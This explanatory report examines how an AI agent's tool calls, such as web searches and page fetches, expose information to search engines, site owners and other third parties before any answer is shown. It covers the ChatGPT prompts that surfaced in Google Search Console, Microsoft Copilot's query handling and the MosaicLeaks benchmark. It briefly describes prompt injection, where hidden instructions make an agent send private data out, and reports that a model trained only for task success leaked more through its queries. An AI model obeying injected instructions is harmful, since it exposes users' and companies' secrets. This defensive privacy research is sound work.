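# Tool calls as actions that third parties see before the user gets an answer

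## What a tool call is and who sees it before the answer

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, read what they return and continue until a task is done. A language model only produces text unless it has tools, which let it search the web, open pages, query a company's database, fill in forms or send email. Each of these actions begins as a *tool call*, a structured request that the model writes and ordinary software executes.

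The user asks for something. The operator, usually a company, deploys the agent and chooses its instructions and tools, and the provider supplies the model. Anyone else who receives or can observe a tool call is a third party, such as a search engine, the owner of a website or the recipient of an email. Third parties matter because, as Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy point out in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), an agent can open a page, send a message or pay someone before any person has looked at its reply. Blocking the reply afterwards does not undo the call.

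### The agent loop

In an invented example, an employee of Corvane, a pump manufacturer, asks the company's agent whether buying another firm, Tarnfield Instruments, would need merger clearance. Merger clearance is the approval that competition authorities in many countries require before one company buys another, usually when the companies' sales or the purchase price exceed a legal threshold. Only a small team at Corvane knows about the possible purchase.

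1. Corvane's application sends the question to the model, along with a list of the tools it may use and the inputs each tool accepts.
2. The model writes a tool call instead of an answer. Here it is a web search for "Tarnfield Instruments merger notification threshold".
3. Software executes the call, and the query goes to a search engine.
4. The software adds the search results to the conversation and passes everything back to the model.
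5. The model writes either an answer or another call. Since the threshold depends on sales figures, it calls a page-fetching tool to open the annual report on Tarnfield's own website, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
6. The model writes its answer, and the employee reads it.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes a similar flow, in which the last step is a final response "or more tool calls". One reply can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. An employee's question may therefore produce a dozen requests to outside systems, none of which the employee typed.

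According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything. It emits a request, and either the operator's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out. So between steps 2 and 3, the Tarnfield query exists only as text inside systems that Corvane and its provider control, and no third party has seen it. Who could stop the query at that point depends on where the tool runs.

Most tools run on the operator's side. The operator's application receives the call, executes it and returns the result, so Corvane's software has the query before anything leaves. Web search and page fetching can also run on the provider's side. Anthropic explains that one request from the application may then set off several searches before any response comes back, and the application usually gets a record of searches that have already finished. However, the provider's loop pauses when it reaches a limit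 on the number of rounds, and it returns control before running a search if the model has called one of the operator's own tools in the same batch. Usually, though, Corvane first sees the query after the search engine has received it, which also limits when Corvane can run its own safety checks.

Many tools come from outside companies through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. The operator's software sends the tool's name and inputs to a server, which may belong to someone else. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that applications show these inputs to the user before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", meaning the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. The protocol does not prescribe a particular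 way of involving the user, so Corvane's employee might see the search query and cancel it, or might see only a spinning icon.

### Who can observe a call

| Observer | What reaches it in the Tarnfield example | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The question, every call, every result and the answer | The whole conversation, within its contract with Corvane |
| Tool vendor | The tool's name and inputs, and the account that sent them | A record of each request, for billing, debugging or security |
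| Search engine | The query, its time and the sender's network address, or the tool vendor's if the vendor passes the query on | A query log, the stored record of requests |
| Visited site (Tarnfield's own) | The page requested, the time, the sender's network address and often the name of its software | An access log |
| Network operator | The sites contacted, the times and the amount of traffic; full queries and pages if it decrypts the traffic | Connection or proxy logs covering many sites |
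| Analytics dashboards | Visits by page, time and origin, and sometimes the search terms behind them | Reports open to the site's staff and to the analytics company |

The provider sees the most, because step 4 resends it the accumulated conversation on every round. It is also the observer that Corvane has a contract with. The third parties see only fragments. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) places its hypothetical eavesdropper at a search provider, a logging layer or a browser extension, where it receives the agent's queries in order but not the private documents, the model's reasoning or the answer. A later section covers how much such an observer can work out. In the Tarnfield case, one fragment is enough to suggest a possible merger, because it contains a company's name next to "merger notification threshold".

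What a fragment reveals about Corvane again depends on where the tool runs. If Corvane's software fetches the annual report from the office network, Tarnfield's access log records a network address that a simple lookup may tie to Corvane. If the provider fetches the page, the log shows the provider's address instead, and if a cloud service hosts Corvane's software, it shows the cloud service's address. Running tools on its own network lets an operator inspect each call before it leaves, but the call then reveals more about the operator's identity.

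Search terms are also exposed because a common form of web search puts them in the address of the page requested. In *HTTP Semantics*, the standard also known as RFC 9110, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) set out the rules of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to request web pages. They warn that web addresses are "intended to be shared, not secured" and that many servers, proxies and browsers log or display them where third parties might look. In a newer standard, *The HTTP QUERY Method*, Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) define a type of request that carries the search terms in its body, partly because systems are more likely to log an address than a body. This reduces exposure to intermediaries, but the search engine still has to read the terms to answer.

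Tool designers can undo such protection by accident. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a tool's developer copy chosen inputs into the headers of a web request, so that routing equipment can direct the traffic without reading the body. The specification warns against doing this with sensitive inputs and gives passwords, keys, tokens and personal data as examples. The name of a takeover target is not among them, so a developer who took the examples for a complete list would see no reason to keep a "company" field out of the headers.

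Analytics tools show calls to people who would never read a log file. When a browser follows a link, it can send a header called Referer (the official spelling) containing the address of the page where the link appeared. Fielding and colleagues list analytics and logging among its uses and note that it may reveal a user's browsing history; a browser may also shorten it to the name of the referring site. An agent that drives a full browser can send this header too, and it also runs the measurement scripts embedded in a page, which report the visit to the analytics company that supplied them. A bare page-fetching tool does neither and appears only in the server's log. Search engines have their own dashboards. Google Search Console, for example, shows a site's owners which queries led Google to display their pages, though it leaves out rare ones. A single search about Tarnfield's merger threshold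 would probably count as rare.

Contracts and law mostly determine how long these records are kept. Fielding and colleagues advise server owners to purge user identifiers, network addresses and query terms once security, auditing and fraud control no longer require them, but they set no number of days, and outsiders cannot check whether owners comply. They also warn that removing names from individual entries generally does not stop someone from identifying a person by the pattern in what remains, and that a trail tied to one client is unsafe to publish even under a pseudonym.

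### Why "read-only" does not mean "without effect"

Both calls in the example are *read-only*, meaning they are intended to fetch information and not to change anything. The web's own standard doesn't assume that such calls have no effects.

Section 9.2.1 of RFC 9110 defines a type of request as "safe" if it is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the server. GET, the ordinary request for a page, is safe, but POST, which hands data to a server for processing and is the usual way to submit a form, is not. The definition still allows a server to respond to a safe request with behaviour that has side effects or is even harmful. Most servers log each request, for example, and the request counts as safe even though the log might fill the disk and bring the server down. Selecting an advertisement is also safe, though it often results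 in a charge to the advertiser's account. If Corvane's agent reaches Tarnfield's site through a sponsored search result, Tarnfield may pay for the visit.

Under the standard, the client "cannot be held accountable" for such extras, since it did not ask for them. This rule divides responsibility between people who write software, and a court or an angry website owner need not adopt it. It is meant to let search-engine crawlers and similar programs follow links without breaking things, but it works only if site owners do their part, and some do not. Fielding and colleagues give the example of an address ending in `page?do=delete`, where opening the page triggers the deletion. The owner must disable such an action when it is requested by a safe method, or automated programs will trigger it. An agent is more dangerous here than a crawler because it may be working inside its user's logged-in account,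 where the delete link works, while crawlers are usually not logged in.

The larger gap is that "safe" refers only to changes the client asks for. Section 9.2.1 doesn't cover what the recipient learns from the request, which the standard addresses in its privacy warnings. A search can therefore meet the definition and still reveal an unannounced takeover to a third party.

Agent software has inherited the same distinction. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can be labelled "read-only", meaning that it does not modify its environment, and separately "open world", meaning that it deals with outside entities. In a March post on these labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says that the typical response to a read-only label from a trusted server is to skip the confirmation dialog. Web search is both read-only and open-world, so an application that checks only the read-only label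 will send the Tarnfield query without asking for confirmation.

The open-world label could in principle catch it, but the project's listed response to that label is mainly that the application should examine the tool's output for untrusted content. The post also mentions a stricter rule, which blocks open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. That rule would stop the search if the agent had first opened Corvane's acquisition files, but it might well not in this example, where the secret was in the employee's own question. The labels are also only hints. A tool with no labels counts as modifying, potentially destructive and open-world, but a dishonest server can attach whatever labels it likes. The Model Context Protocol project says that any guarantee against exfiltration should come from network controls or sandboxing.

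Safety research sometimes makes the same simplification. Nawal and colleagues tested whether models would fetch a given page to help with a harmful request. They scored the harm in the eventual response and treated the fetch itself as harmless because the tool was read-only. This was reasonable for their experiment, since the software returned stored copies and no website received a visit, but it would be a poor assumption for the live web.

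### Kinds of harm, and whether withholding the answer undoes them

Suppose Corvane's system checks the finished answer, classifies it as legal advice the agent may not give, and shows the employee a refusal. The agent had already run the search and visited Tarnfield's website seconds earlier.

*Disclosure of content* has already happened, because the words "Tarnfield Instruments" are in the search engine's log and the refusal doesn't remove them. Corvane could ask for deletion, but the outcome depends on the goodwill or legal duties of whoever holds the record. This disclosure was accidental, but an attacker can also cause one through *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a page or email so that an agent reading it sends private data out.

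An observer may also learn something that no single request contained, which is called *inference from patterns*. Its cumulative form is the mosaic effect, in which several harmless-looking pieces of information reveal something private when combined. Even if the agent had never typed the word "merger", a series of requests for Tarnfield's accounts, Tarnfield's list of shareholders and a competition authority's fee table would have suggested much the same thing. Stopping the loop early would have left fewer requests for an observer to see, but withholding the answer would not, because the answer comes after the last call.

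A call can also be an *unwanted act on someone else's system*. If the agent had found an enquiry form on the competition authority's website, filled in both companies' names and submitted it, an official might now be reading it. Reversing such an act takes a further act, which the other system has to permit. HTTP has a DELETE request, but Fielding and colleagues describe it as removing the link between an address and its content. Whether the stored information is also destroyed depends on the server. There is usually no equivalent for a sent email.

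*Reputational harm* depends on what outsiders think of the calls they see. Tarnfield's managers may resent learning of a bid from their visitor statistics, and the official may think less of a company that automates its enquiries. Blocking an answer prevents the embarrassment of a bad answer being passed around, but it cannot change the opinion of someone who saw only the call.

The refusal also removes only some of Corvane's *legal exposure*. Corvane avoids responsibility for wrong advice it never gave, but if it had promised Tarnfield's owners confidentiality, the search may already have broken that promise. The calls are also evidence of what Corvane was considering and when, and an opposing lawyer can ask for the evidence in Corvane's own logs.

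## Search queries passed to outside providers: ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Corvane's search about Tarnfield left a record in a search engine's log, which few people outside the search company would ordinarily read. But in September 2025, some website owners found what looked like other people's ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners.

Google counts an *impression* each time a page appears in its results, and Search Console shows the site's owner the query that led to it, even if nobody visits the site. An agent can therefore reveal a query to the owner of a page it never opened.

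### How ChatGPT prompts reached website owners

Jason Packer, the founder of the analytics firm Quantable, was used to seeing entries of a few words in Search Console. According to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, he found about 200 that were short texts instead. Some were very personal, and every one began with a ChatGPT address. Packer investigated with Slobodan Manić, a web optimisation consultant. As TechSpot reports, they spent weeks trying different inputs and examining how ChatGPT's search worked. Packer published their findings on Quantable's blog that October, with roughly this chain of events:

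1. A user types a prompt into ChatGPT. Normally the model searches the web only if it judges that the question needs recent or outside information. One version of the page, though, carried the setting "hints=search", which made it search almost every time.
2. ChatGPT sends a query to Google. The query should consist of a few relevant terms, but a fault put the whole prompt into it, and a bug in the prompt box added an OpenAI web address at the front.
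3. Google treats the address as search terms, splits it into "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", and returns pages that rank well for those words.
4. Each of those pages gains an impression.
5. Search Console shows the query, prompt included, to the owners of those pages.

The stray address in step 2 largely determined who could read the prompts. A question about a dispute with a landlord would normally bring up sites about tenancy. With OpenAI's address in front, it also matched sites that ranked for "chatgpt", which probably explains how so many unrelated prompts collected in one report. The address also helped to expose the fault, because without it the same prompts might have scattered across the reports of hundreds of sites, whose owners would have had little reason to connect them with ChatGPT.

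In *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet*, a Hacker News discussion of the case, Packer wrote that Search Console's threshold for low-volume queries should have kept many of the prompts out, and he could not say why it hadn't. He added that Google built its filters for traditional keyword searches, not prompts. A long personal prompt is nearly always unique, so a filter for rare queries should catch it most easily. If the filter missed those prompts, Corvane can't count on it to hide shorter ones.

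The people whose prompts appeared in Search Console had apparently only typed a question, whereas users in an earlier ChatGPT leak that summer had switched on a sharing option, even if many misunderstood it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the feature, which let search engines index shared conversations, after the magazine Fast Company found thousands of them in Google's results. OpenAI called the feature a "short-lived experiment".

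### What OpenAI fixed and what stayed unconfirmed

According to BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places*, OpenAI told the news site Ars Technica that it knew of the problem and had fixed an error that temporarily affected how a "small number of search queries" were routed. It did not say how many. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, according to TechSpot, so a fault affecting one user in 100,000 would have exposed about 7,000 people.

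OpenAI did not directly confirm that the strings were ChatGPT prompts, and Packer was not completely certain. He based his conclusion on the entries' contents, the address at the start of each one, and earlier reports that OpenAI was collecting Google's search results. The announcement of a fix strengthens his case, because OpenAI would have had nothing to fix if the strings had come from somewhere else.

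In weeks of testing, Packer and Manić observed that one version of the page forced ChatGPT to search, and they traced the address to the words Google matched. But Packer wrote on Hacker News that he had shown only that the error had existed, not how to reproduce it. The explanation in step 2, that the software skipped the usual rewriting of the prompt, is Packer's reading of OpenAI's statement.

How the queries reach Google is also disputed. Packer argued that queries sent through a private data connection would not show up in Search Console, so something must have been searching Google much as a member of the public does. He took this as a sign of *scraping*, in which software requests public pages in bulk and copies their contents. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it. In July 2025, the search consultant Aleyda Solis had reached a related conclusion by another method in *Confirmed*. She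 published a new page without submitting it to any search engine, checked that ChatGPT could not find it, and concluded from what followed that ChatGPT's answers relied on the snippets in Google's results. Her test suggests that Google's results reach ChatGPT, but it doesn't show who fetches them. As heise online points out, another company may handle the searches for OpenAI, in which case that company would also have a copy of the prompts.

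One participant on Hacker News thought a mistaken call to the search tool was a more likely explanation than scraping. Packer agreed that there had been a mistake. Both explanations could be true, and Google received the user's prompt either way. But the route affects how a search company handles the query. The company can promise a business customer that it will restrict its use of the customer's queries, but it presumably treats a query that arrives through its public search page like anyone else's, including by showing it in Search Console.

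Packer and Manić did not know whether OpenAI had fixed every way prompts could leak or only the one that added the stray address. Even a complete fix would only restore the intended behaviour, in which ChatGPT sends a shorter query. Packer warned that these queries could still reveal what a user intends, though less obviously than a raw prompt. When asked if it was safe for a company that cares about privacy to turn on web search, he said he "definitely wouldn't".

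The fix also left previously leaked prompts in Search Console, and the people who wrote them cannot remove them. Search Console reports cover the past sixteen months, so entries from September 2025 would remain visible until about January 2027 unless Google deleted them sooner. A site owner who exported the report can keep it indefinitely.

Agents' search queries may also have done site owners a smaller harm by distorting the statistics they use to judge their websites. Many had noticed impressions rising in Search Console while clicks fell, a pattern that search analysts nicknamed the "crocodile mouth". Packer and Manić suspect that long machine-written queries contributed to it, but nobody has shown how much of the gap they caused.

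### Fragments of AI Mode conversations

Google's own AI search also adds users' messages to the same Search Console reports, by design. In AI Mode, a form of Google Search in which the user converses with a model, Google treats every follow-up message as a new query. If someone tells the model "yes go on" and a page appears in the next response, the page's owner sees an impression for "yes go on". In August 2026 Anastasia Kourou, who works in search-engine optimisation, asked John Mueller of Google about the queries "yes", "yes go on" and "yes, pricing" in her report, and he confirmed that the report includes data from AI Mode.

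The exchange prompted Suganthan, a search specialist, to examine sixteen months of data from his own site, as he describes in *Yes, Go On* (2026). He listed patterns that a typed search would rarely match, such as bare replies, requests to an assistant, or questions like "is it free", in which "it" refers to something said earlier. The patterns matched 1,127 queries with a total of 20,300 impressions, compared with millions of ordinary impressions.

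Suganthan ties only two groups of the 1,127 queries specifically to AI Mode, bare replies such as "yes" and changes of direction such as "what about gemini". The largest group, 559 queries with 8,834 impressions, consists of questions that sound addressed to a listener. Another 124 came from commercial tools that send the same prompts on a schedule to measure how often AI answers mention a company. Some entries are error messages or spreadsheet headings that a person or program pasted into a search box.

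The bare replies are few, but they are good evidence. "Yes" had 110 impressions on Suganthan's site, at an average position of 4.5. A small site could hardly rank that high for "yes" in an ordinary search, but a link inside an AI response takes the position of the whole response. The timing also fits. Suganthan found no such replies from April to November 2025 and a few in December, and they have brought 20 to 30 impressions a month since March 2026.

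Most of this reveals little. A site owner who sees "yes" in Search Console can't tell who wrote it or what they were agreeing to. Longer entries can reveal more. In one, someone had pasted the full text of a rejection email from the support team at X, the social network. Another, "you didnt give me the link", is evidently a user complaining to the model. AI Mode gives users no sign that it may be sending lines from their private conversations to strangers.

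Another group of queries, more directly relevant to agents, contains complete instructions written for software, which tell a model to search the web, return the three most relevant results and not invent any. Most of the group's 2,181 impressions came from one prompt about the weather in Dubai, which an unknown system ran repeatedly for five days in July. As in the ChatGPT case, Google received a full set of instructions when a few search terms would have been enough. These instructions were harmless, but a developer who included a customer's name or a confidential project in such a template would send that to Google too.

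These figures all come from one site, which probably attracts more of this traffic than most because it covers AI tools and search. The patterns match only the form of a query, so they will include some searches that people typed by hand. They work mainly in English. They also miss many conversational queries, because Google withholds the text of rare queries and most remarks in a conversation are rare. Over a recent 59-day period, 57.7 percent of the site's impressions had no query text, though Suganthan cannot tell how many of those were conversational.

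Chris Long, co-founder of the search agency Nectiv, found similar entries on several other sites. In Search Engine Land's *How to see AI search prompts inside Google Search Console*, he describes filtering the reports for queries of ten words or more. Many read like prompts, including a request for a full day's itinerary in a national park. Long suspects that AI Mode is the main source, but he admits he has no direct evidence and that people may have begun to write to Google as they would to a chatbot.

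### How Microsoft 365 Copilot writes its queries

Microsoft documents a design that should prevent the main fault in the ChatGPT case. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office work that can draw on a company's emails, chats and files, and Copilot Chat is a related product that relies mainly on the web. Both search through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft says Copilot picks out the parts of a prompt that would benefit from a web search and writes a query of a few words. It sends the entire prompt only if it is very short, such as "local weather". It doesn't send whole files, and it leaves out identifiers from the user's work account, including the username, the company's domain and the company's Microsoft ID number.

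Microsoft illustrates this with examples about two fictitious companies, Fabrikam and Contoso. The examples include a possible takeover, so they are easy to compare with Corvane's case.

| What the employee asks | Query sent to Bing | What the query reveals |
|---|---|---|
| For Fabrikam's finances and strategy, because "we're considering a possible acquisition" | "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials" | An interest in Fabrikam, but not the acquisition |
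| Whether Fabrikam has announced an approach like the one in an internal strategy document | "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements" | The main theme of the internal document |
| What a coworker decided about shipping a Contoso product | The coworker's name, followed by "decision about shipping Contoso product" | A coworker's name and the subject of an internal decision |
| Who the employee's manager is, and what the public can find out about them | The manager's name | A name that Copilot looked up in company data |
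| For a document that a coworker wrote last week | None | Nothing |

The design works well in the first row, where the secret is only background. Copilot drops it because Bing does not need it to find Fabrikam's accounts. The design would probably protect Corvane's employee less, because rewriting cannot easily remove the subject of a question. The employee's question was whether buying Tarnfield would need merger clearance, and a search that left out the word "merger" would not answer it.

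The second and third rows show a different weakness. Copilot may take words from a document that the employee refers to in the prompt or has open while using Copilot in an application such as Word. The file itself stays inside Microsoft 365, but its main theme ends up in the query. In the shipping example, Copilot sends Bing a coworker's name and an internal matter, but this doesn't help the employee because the web has nothing relevant for Copilot to use.

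Removing account identifiers does not help here, because the revealing words are in the query text. The coworker's name and the product's name might still be enough for Bing to work out which company asked about the shipping decision.

### Which terms apply after a query leaves

Different contract terms apply once Copilot sends a query to Bing. Microsoft keeps an employee's prompts and Copilot's answers within Microsoft 365, where its Data Protection Addendum, the part of a business customer's contract that governs how Microsoft handles the customer's data, applies. Under the addendum, Microsoft acts as a *processor*, a term from European data-protection law for a company that handles personal data on someone else's instructions. For the query sent to Bing, Microsoft acts as a *controller*, which decides for itself why and how it uses the data. That query falls under the Microsoft Services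 Agreement and the company's general Privacy Statement instead of the addendum, together with some extra promises in the terms for Copilot.

Microsoft promises not to use the queries to improve Bing, build advertising profiles, track users' behaviour or train foundation models, and not to share them with advertisers. It treats the queries as the customer's confidential information, and they do not affect Bing's search ranking or its suggestions to other users. These promises do not mention reports to website owners, through which the ChatGPT prompts leaked, but the promise of confidentiality seems to rule out showing those owners an identifiable customer's queries.

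Two protections that large organisations often depend on do not cover Copilot's search queries: the EU Data Boundary, which is Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data in Europe, and its arrangements for complying with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. If a hospital employee's question led Copilot to put a patient's name into a search, the name would leave the part of the service that the hospital presumably chose because it complies with HIPAA.

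Developers who build their own agents get weaker terms. Their agents can search the web through Grounding with Bing Search, a service available in, for example, Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* exclude this service from the Data Protection Addendum, which contains the customer's usual legal safeguards. They also state that customer data "will flow outside Customer's compliance and Geo boundary", so the customer's choice of region does not apply to the search.

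Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) permit Microsoft to collect a user's network address, the request, the time and the results. The data the agent sends is not "Customer Data" under the contract, and only the Privacy Statement governs how Microsoft stores and uses it. Microsoft and the customer are independent controllers under European law, so the customer is responsible for its own compliance and cannot treat Microsoft as a contractor that follows its instructions. The customer must also link to the Privacy Statement in the terms it shows its users.

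Another clause forbids the customer to "obscure or alter the source of queries" that come from its application. This appears to rule out some ways of hiding which application sent a query, such as passing it through an unrelated company's system. A developer can still remove names and secrets from the query text, which is probably the most useful precaution.

Microsoft has since extended some of Copilot's promises to other products, including Copilot Studio, which lets companies build agents with less programming. In its *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data* (2026), Microsoft promised to keep these agents' Bing queries confidential and not to use them for advertising, improving Bing or training AI. The promises took effect in February and cover queries from users signed in with a work account. They do not seem to cover agents on public websites where visitors do not sign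 in.

In June, PPC Land (2026) reported that Microsoft had launched Web IQ, a set of search tools for AI agents that search repeatedly and need results quickly. Microsoft excludes Web IQ from the Data Protection Addendum in much the same words it uses for Grounding with Bing, and gives the same warning about data leaving the customer's boundary. The exclusion matters more for Web IQ because a service designed for agents will probably carry many more queries per task than one designed for people.

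Neither the documentation for Copilot's web search nor the terms for Grounding with Bing specify how many days Microsoft keeps a query before deleting it. Both refer customers to Microsoft's Privacy Statement.

Some AI companies acknowledge that their search provider may keep the queries they send. Windsurf, which makes a programming tool with a built-in AI agent, says it sends Bing queries derived from a user's inputs and past conversations, and potentially from the user's code, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Windsurf also says it has no *zero data retention* agreement for these queries, meaning one that would require Bing to keep nothing after answering. A promise from Windsurf about code can't cover what Bing keeps, though a programmer might reasonably assume it covers everything the agent does with that code.

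### What administrators can switch off, block or audit

A company that finds these terms unacceptable can turn web search off with Microsoft's "Allow web search in Copilot" policy, which administrators can apply to everyone or to particular groups. A middle setting turns search off in Copilot's Work mode, where it uses company data, but leaves it on in Web mode and in Copilot Chat. This setting resembles the rule in the Model Context Protocol project's post that blocks outside tools once an agent has opened private data. The setting would prevent the leak from the clean-energy document, because Copilot could not read the document and search the web in the same mode, but an employee could still type the question about Tarnfield in Web mode.

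Web search is generally on by default. The main exception is Microsoft's cloud for US government customers, where it is off by default. Employees also have their own switch for web search, and in July Microsoft (2026) announced that it would extend this switch across both Copilot and Copilot Chat wherever the administrator permits searching. Turning off "optional connected experiences" in Word or Excel has no effect on web search, though employees may think it stops Copilot from contacting outside services.

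According to Microsoft, Copilot also shows users the exact keywords it sent, alongside the sources it cites. The keywords appear in the chat product but not in the Copilot panel inside Word or PowerPoint, and they disappear from the conversation after 24 hours. Administrators have a longer-lasting record of the exact queries, which they can search, audit and retrieve for a lawsuit with the same tools they use for prompts and answers. Corvane's security team could therefore discover that an employee's question had sent Tarnfield's name to Bing, though only after Bing had received it. ChatGPT's users could not check this in 2025.

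In March, Microsoft (2026) announced a control that extends *data loss prevention* to Copilot's web searches. Data loss prevention software looks for sensitive information and stops it from leaving a company. In Copilot, it examines the prompt before anything goes to the outside search service. If it finds sensitive data, Copilot sends no query and answers from the company's own information.

Administrators have to set this up themselves, and its value depends on what they set it to look for. The software easily recognises information with a fixed format, such as a payment card number. A takeover target's name looks like any other company name, so Corvane would have to add Tarnfield to the list of terms to detect, revealing to whoever maintains the list that Tarnfield is sensitive. The announcement also describes a check on the prompt, but a check that reads only the prompt would miss words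 that Copilot can add to the query, as it did with "clean energy policy".

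## What observers can infer from an agent's queries and traffic

Copilot's data loss check examines one prompt at a time, but whoever receives an agent's queries can read them together. Corvane's agent revealed the secret in a single search. More often, an observer would have to combine details from several queries to infer a secret, which is known as the mosaic effect. Gurung and colleagues built the MosaicLeaks benchmark to measure how often this works.

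### How three searches reveal a private figure

The benchmark has 1,001 research tasks. Each is a chain of two to seven questions, and most chains mix questions about a company's internal documents with questions about public web pages. Each answer supplies a name or number needed for a later question, so the agent may include private information in its next web search. A second language model acts as the observer and sees only the web queries.

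In one example, the agent has to find out how much online traffic grew in 2020 at Lee's Market, an invented retailer. The answer, 15 percent, is in an internal document, but the agent also searches the web for it twice, naming Lee's Market. The agent then has to answer a question that uses the same figure, such as in which year Instagram's "content share" was 15 percent, so its third web query contains the figure.

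The first two queries show the observer what the agent is looking for. The third is on an unrelated subject but contains a specific number, so the observer can conclude that the number was the answer. A filter that checked each query for confidential facts would let all three through, because the first two contain no figure and the third doesn't name the company.

Gurung and colleagues count three levels of leakage:

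- *Intent leakage*: the observer guesses which questions the agent is researching. A judge, also a language model, compares the guesses with the real questions and scores them out of five, and a high score counts as a leak.
- *Answer leakage*: the observer is given private questions about the company, such as "What was Lee's Market's 2020 traffic growth?", and gets at least one fully right.
- *Full-information leakage*: the observer gets no questions and still states at least one private fact correctly.

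Their main measure, *Privacy Leakage*, is the share of tasks in which at least one of the observer's answers or claims fully or partly matches a private fact. It excludes leaks of intent because the researchers consider them the least serious. For Corvane, though, a leak of intent would be the most serious kind, because the secret is that anyone there is asking about a merger.

### Leakage by model, with and without a privacy instruction

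Gurung and colleagues tested six openly available models on 344 of the tasks. A task counts as solved in the table if the agent answered every question in the chain correctly.

| Model | Tasks solved | Intent leakage | Privacy Leakage | Privacy Leakage with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 51.1% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 45.8% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
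| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.3% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 25.8% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

Gemma4 solved the most tasks and had the lowest Privacy Leakage, so an agent doesn't have to leak to be good at research. Chroma Context-1 also leaked relatively little, but it solved too few tasks for that to be a good reason to use it.

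The privacy instruction explained to the model how its web queries could reveal company information. It removed most of Gemma4's leakage but none of StepFun's. Where it helped, it seems to have worked mainly by making the model search the web less often, while the wording of the remaining queries changed little. The effect on accuracy also varied by model. GPT-OSS-20B solved 58.3 percent of the tasks with the instruction, up from 52.4 percent, but Qwen3-4B dropped to 44.5 percent. An operator who adds such an instruction would have to test it on the model in use.

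### Why training for success made leakage worse

Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. At first they rewarded only good research, meaning that the agent searched the right source, found the right document and chose to read it. The share of tasks solved rose to 59.3 percent, but Privacy Leakage rose to 51.8 percent. The trained model made 7.4 web queries per task, up from 3.8 before training. The extra queries improved its chances of finding the document, and the reward included no penalty for the information they revealed.

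Their proposed method, Privacy-Aware Deep Research (PA-DR), adds a penalty for leaking. Using a large model to judge every query during training would cost too much, so they trained a small classifier on 26,734 judged examples. It estimates the probability, P, that a set of queries leaks. Each time the agent issues a new batch of queries, the method calculates two costs:

- Direct cost = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)
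- Mosaic cost = max(0, P(earlier and new batches together) − max(P(earlier batches), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier gives the third Lee's Market query a probability of 0.1 on its own, the first two queries 0.4, and all three together 0.9. The direct cost is zero, and the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The penalty therefore falls on the third query, which completed the leak, and the agent can learn which step to change. The method considers earlier batches only from the current question and the one before it, so it could miss a leak that builds up over a longer stretch.

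| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks solved | Web queries per task | Intent leakage | Privacy Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 3.8 | 51.1% | 34.0% |
| Trained for task success only | 59.3% | 7.4 | 63.5% | 51.8% |
| Trained with PA-DR | 58.1% | 5.1 | 24.2% | 6.5% |
| PA-DR, with names from internal documents removed | 57.5% | 5.2 | 14.0% | 2.0% |

The PA-DR model searched the web more often than the original, so the improvement must come from the content of its queries. It named the company in 16.8 percent of its web queries, compared with 42.9 percent for the original model, and included a percentage in 5.3 percent, down from 17.3 percent. Leakage stayed at about 15 percent when Gurung and colleagues trained with only the direct penalty, or with a version that penalised only combinations, so both penalties were necessary.

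Training also worked on two other small models, although one of them, Gemma-3-4B, leaked more afterward. It had hardly used the web before training and had leaked in only 0.7 percent of tasks. PA-DR more than doubled the share of tasks the model solved, but it also taught the model to search, and leakage rose to 3.7 percent.

The last row of the table shows results for the original model with a simple filter that needs no training. The filter keeps track of the company's name and other names that the agent has seen in internal documents, and deletes them from outgoing web queries. It cut Privacy Leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 percent without reducing accuracy, so it is the obvious first step for an operator who can't retrain a model. A stricter filter that deletes every name reduced leakage to 3.8 percent, but the model then solved only 42.5 percent of the tasks. Neither these filters nor Copilot's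 query rewriting can hide a name that is the subject of the question, as Tarnfield's is.

### How far the MosaicLeaks figures carry over

The leakage rates come from tasks designed to cause leaks. For each candidate question, Gurung and colleagues had a model write trial searches for each link between documents, and rejected the question if none of the searches contained the linking detail. The internal documents are synthetic and belong to three invented companies. The observer sees every query from one task, in order and without other traffic, whereas a real search provider might receive only some of the queries, mixed with those from a few hundred other employees. The researchers describe their setting as a stress test, so an ordinary office should expect lower rates.

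The measured leakage also depends on which model acts as observer and judge. StepFun-3.5-Flash wrote the list of private facts, labelled the classifier's training examples, acted as the observer and graded the results, and nobody checked its verdicts on leakage by hand. Gurung and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 100 tasks with Opus 4.7 as both observer and judge. The ranking stayed the same, with PA-DR far ahead, but the leakage rates were higher. Privacy Leakage for the PA-DR model rose from 7.3 percent under StepFun to 14.3 percent under Opus, and intent leakage rose from 19.0 percent to 75.7 percent.

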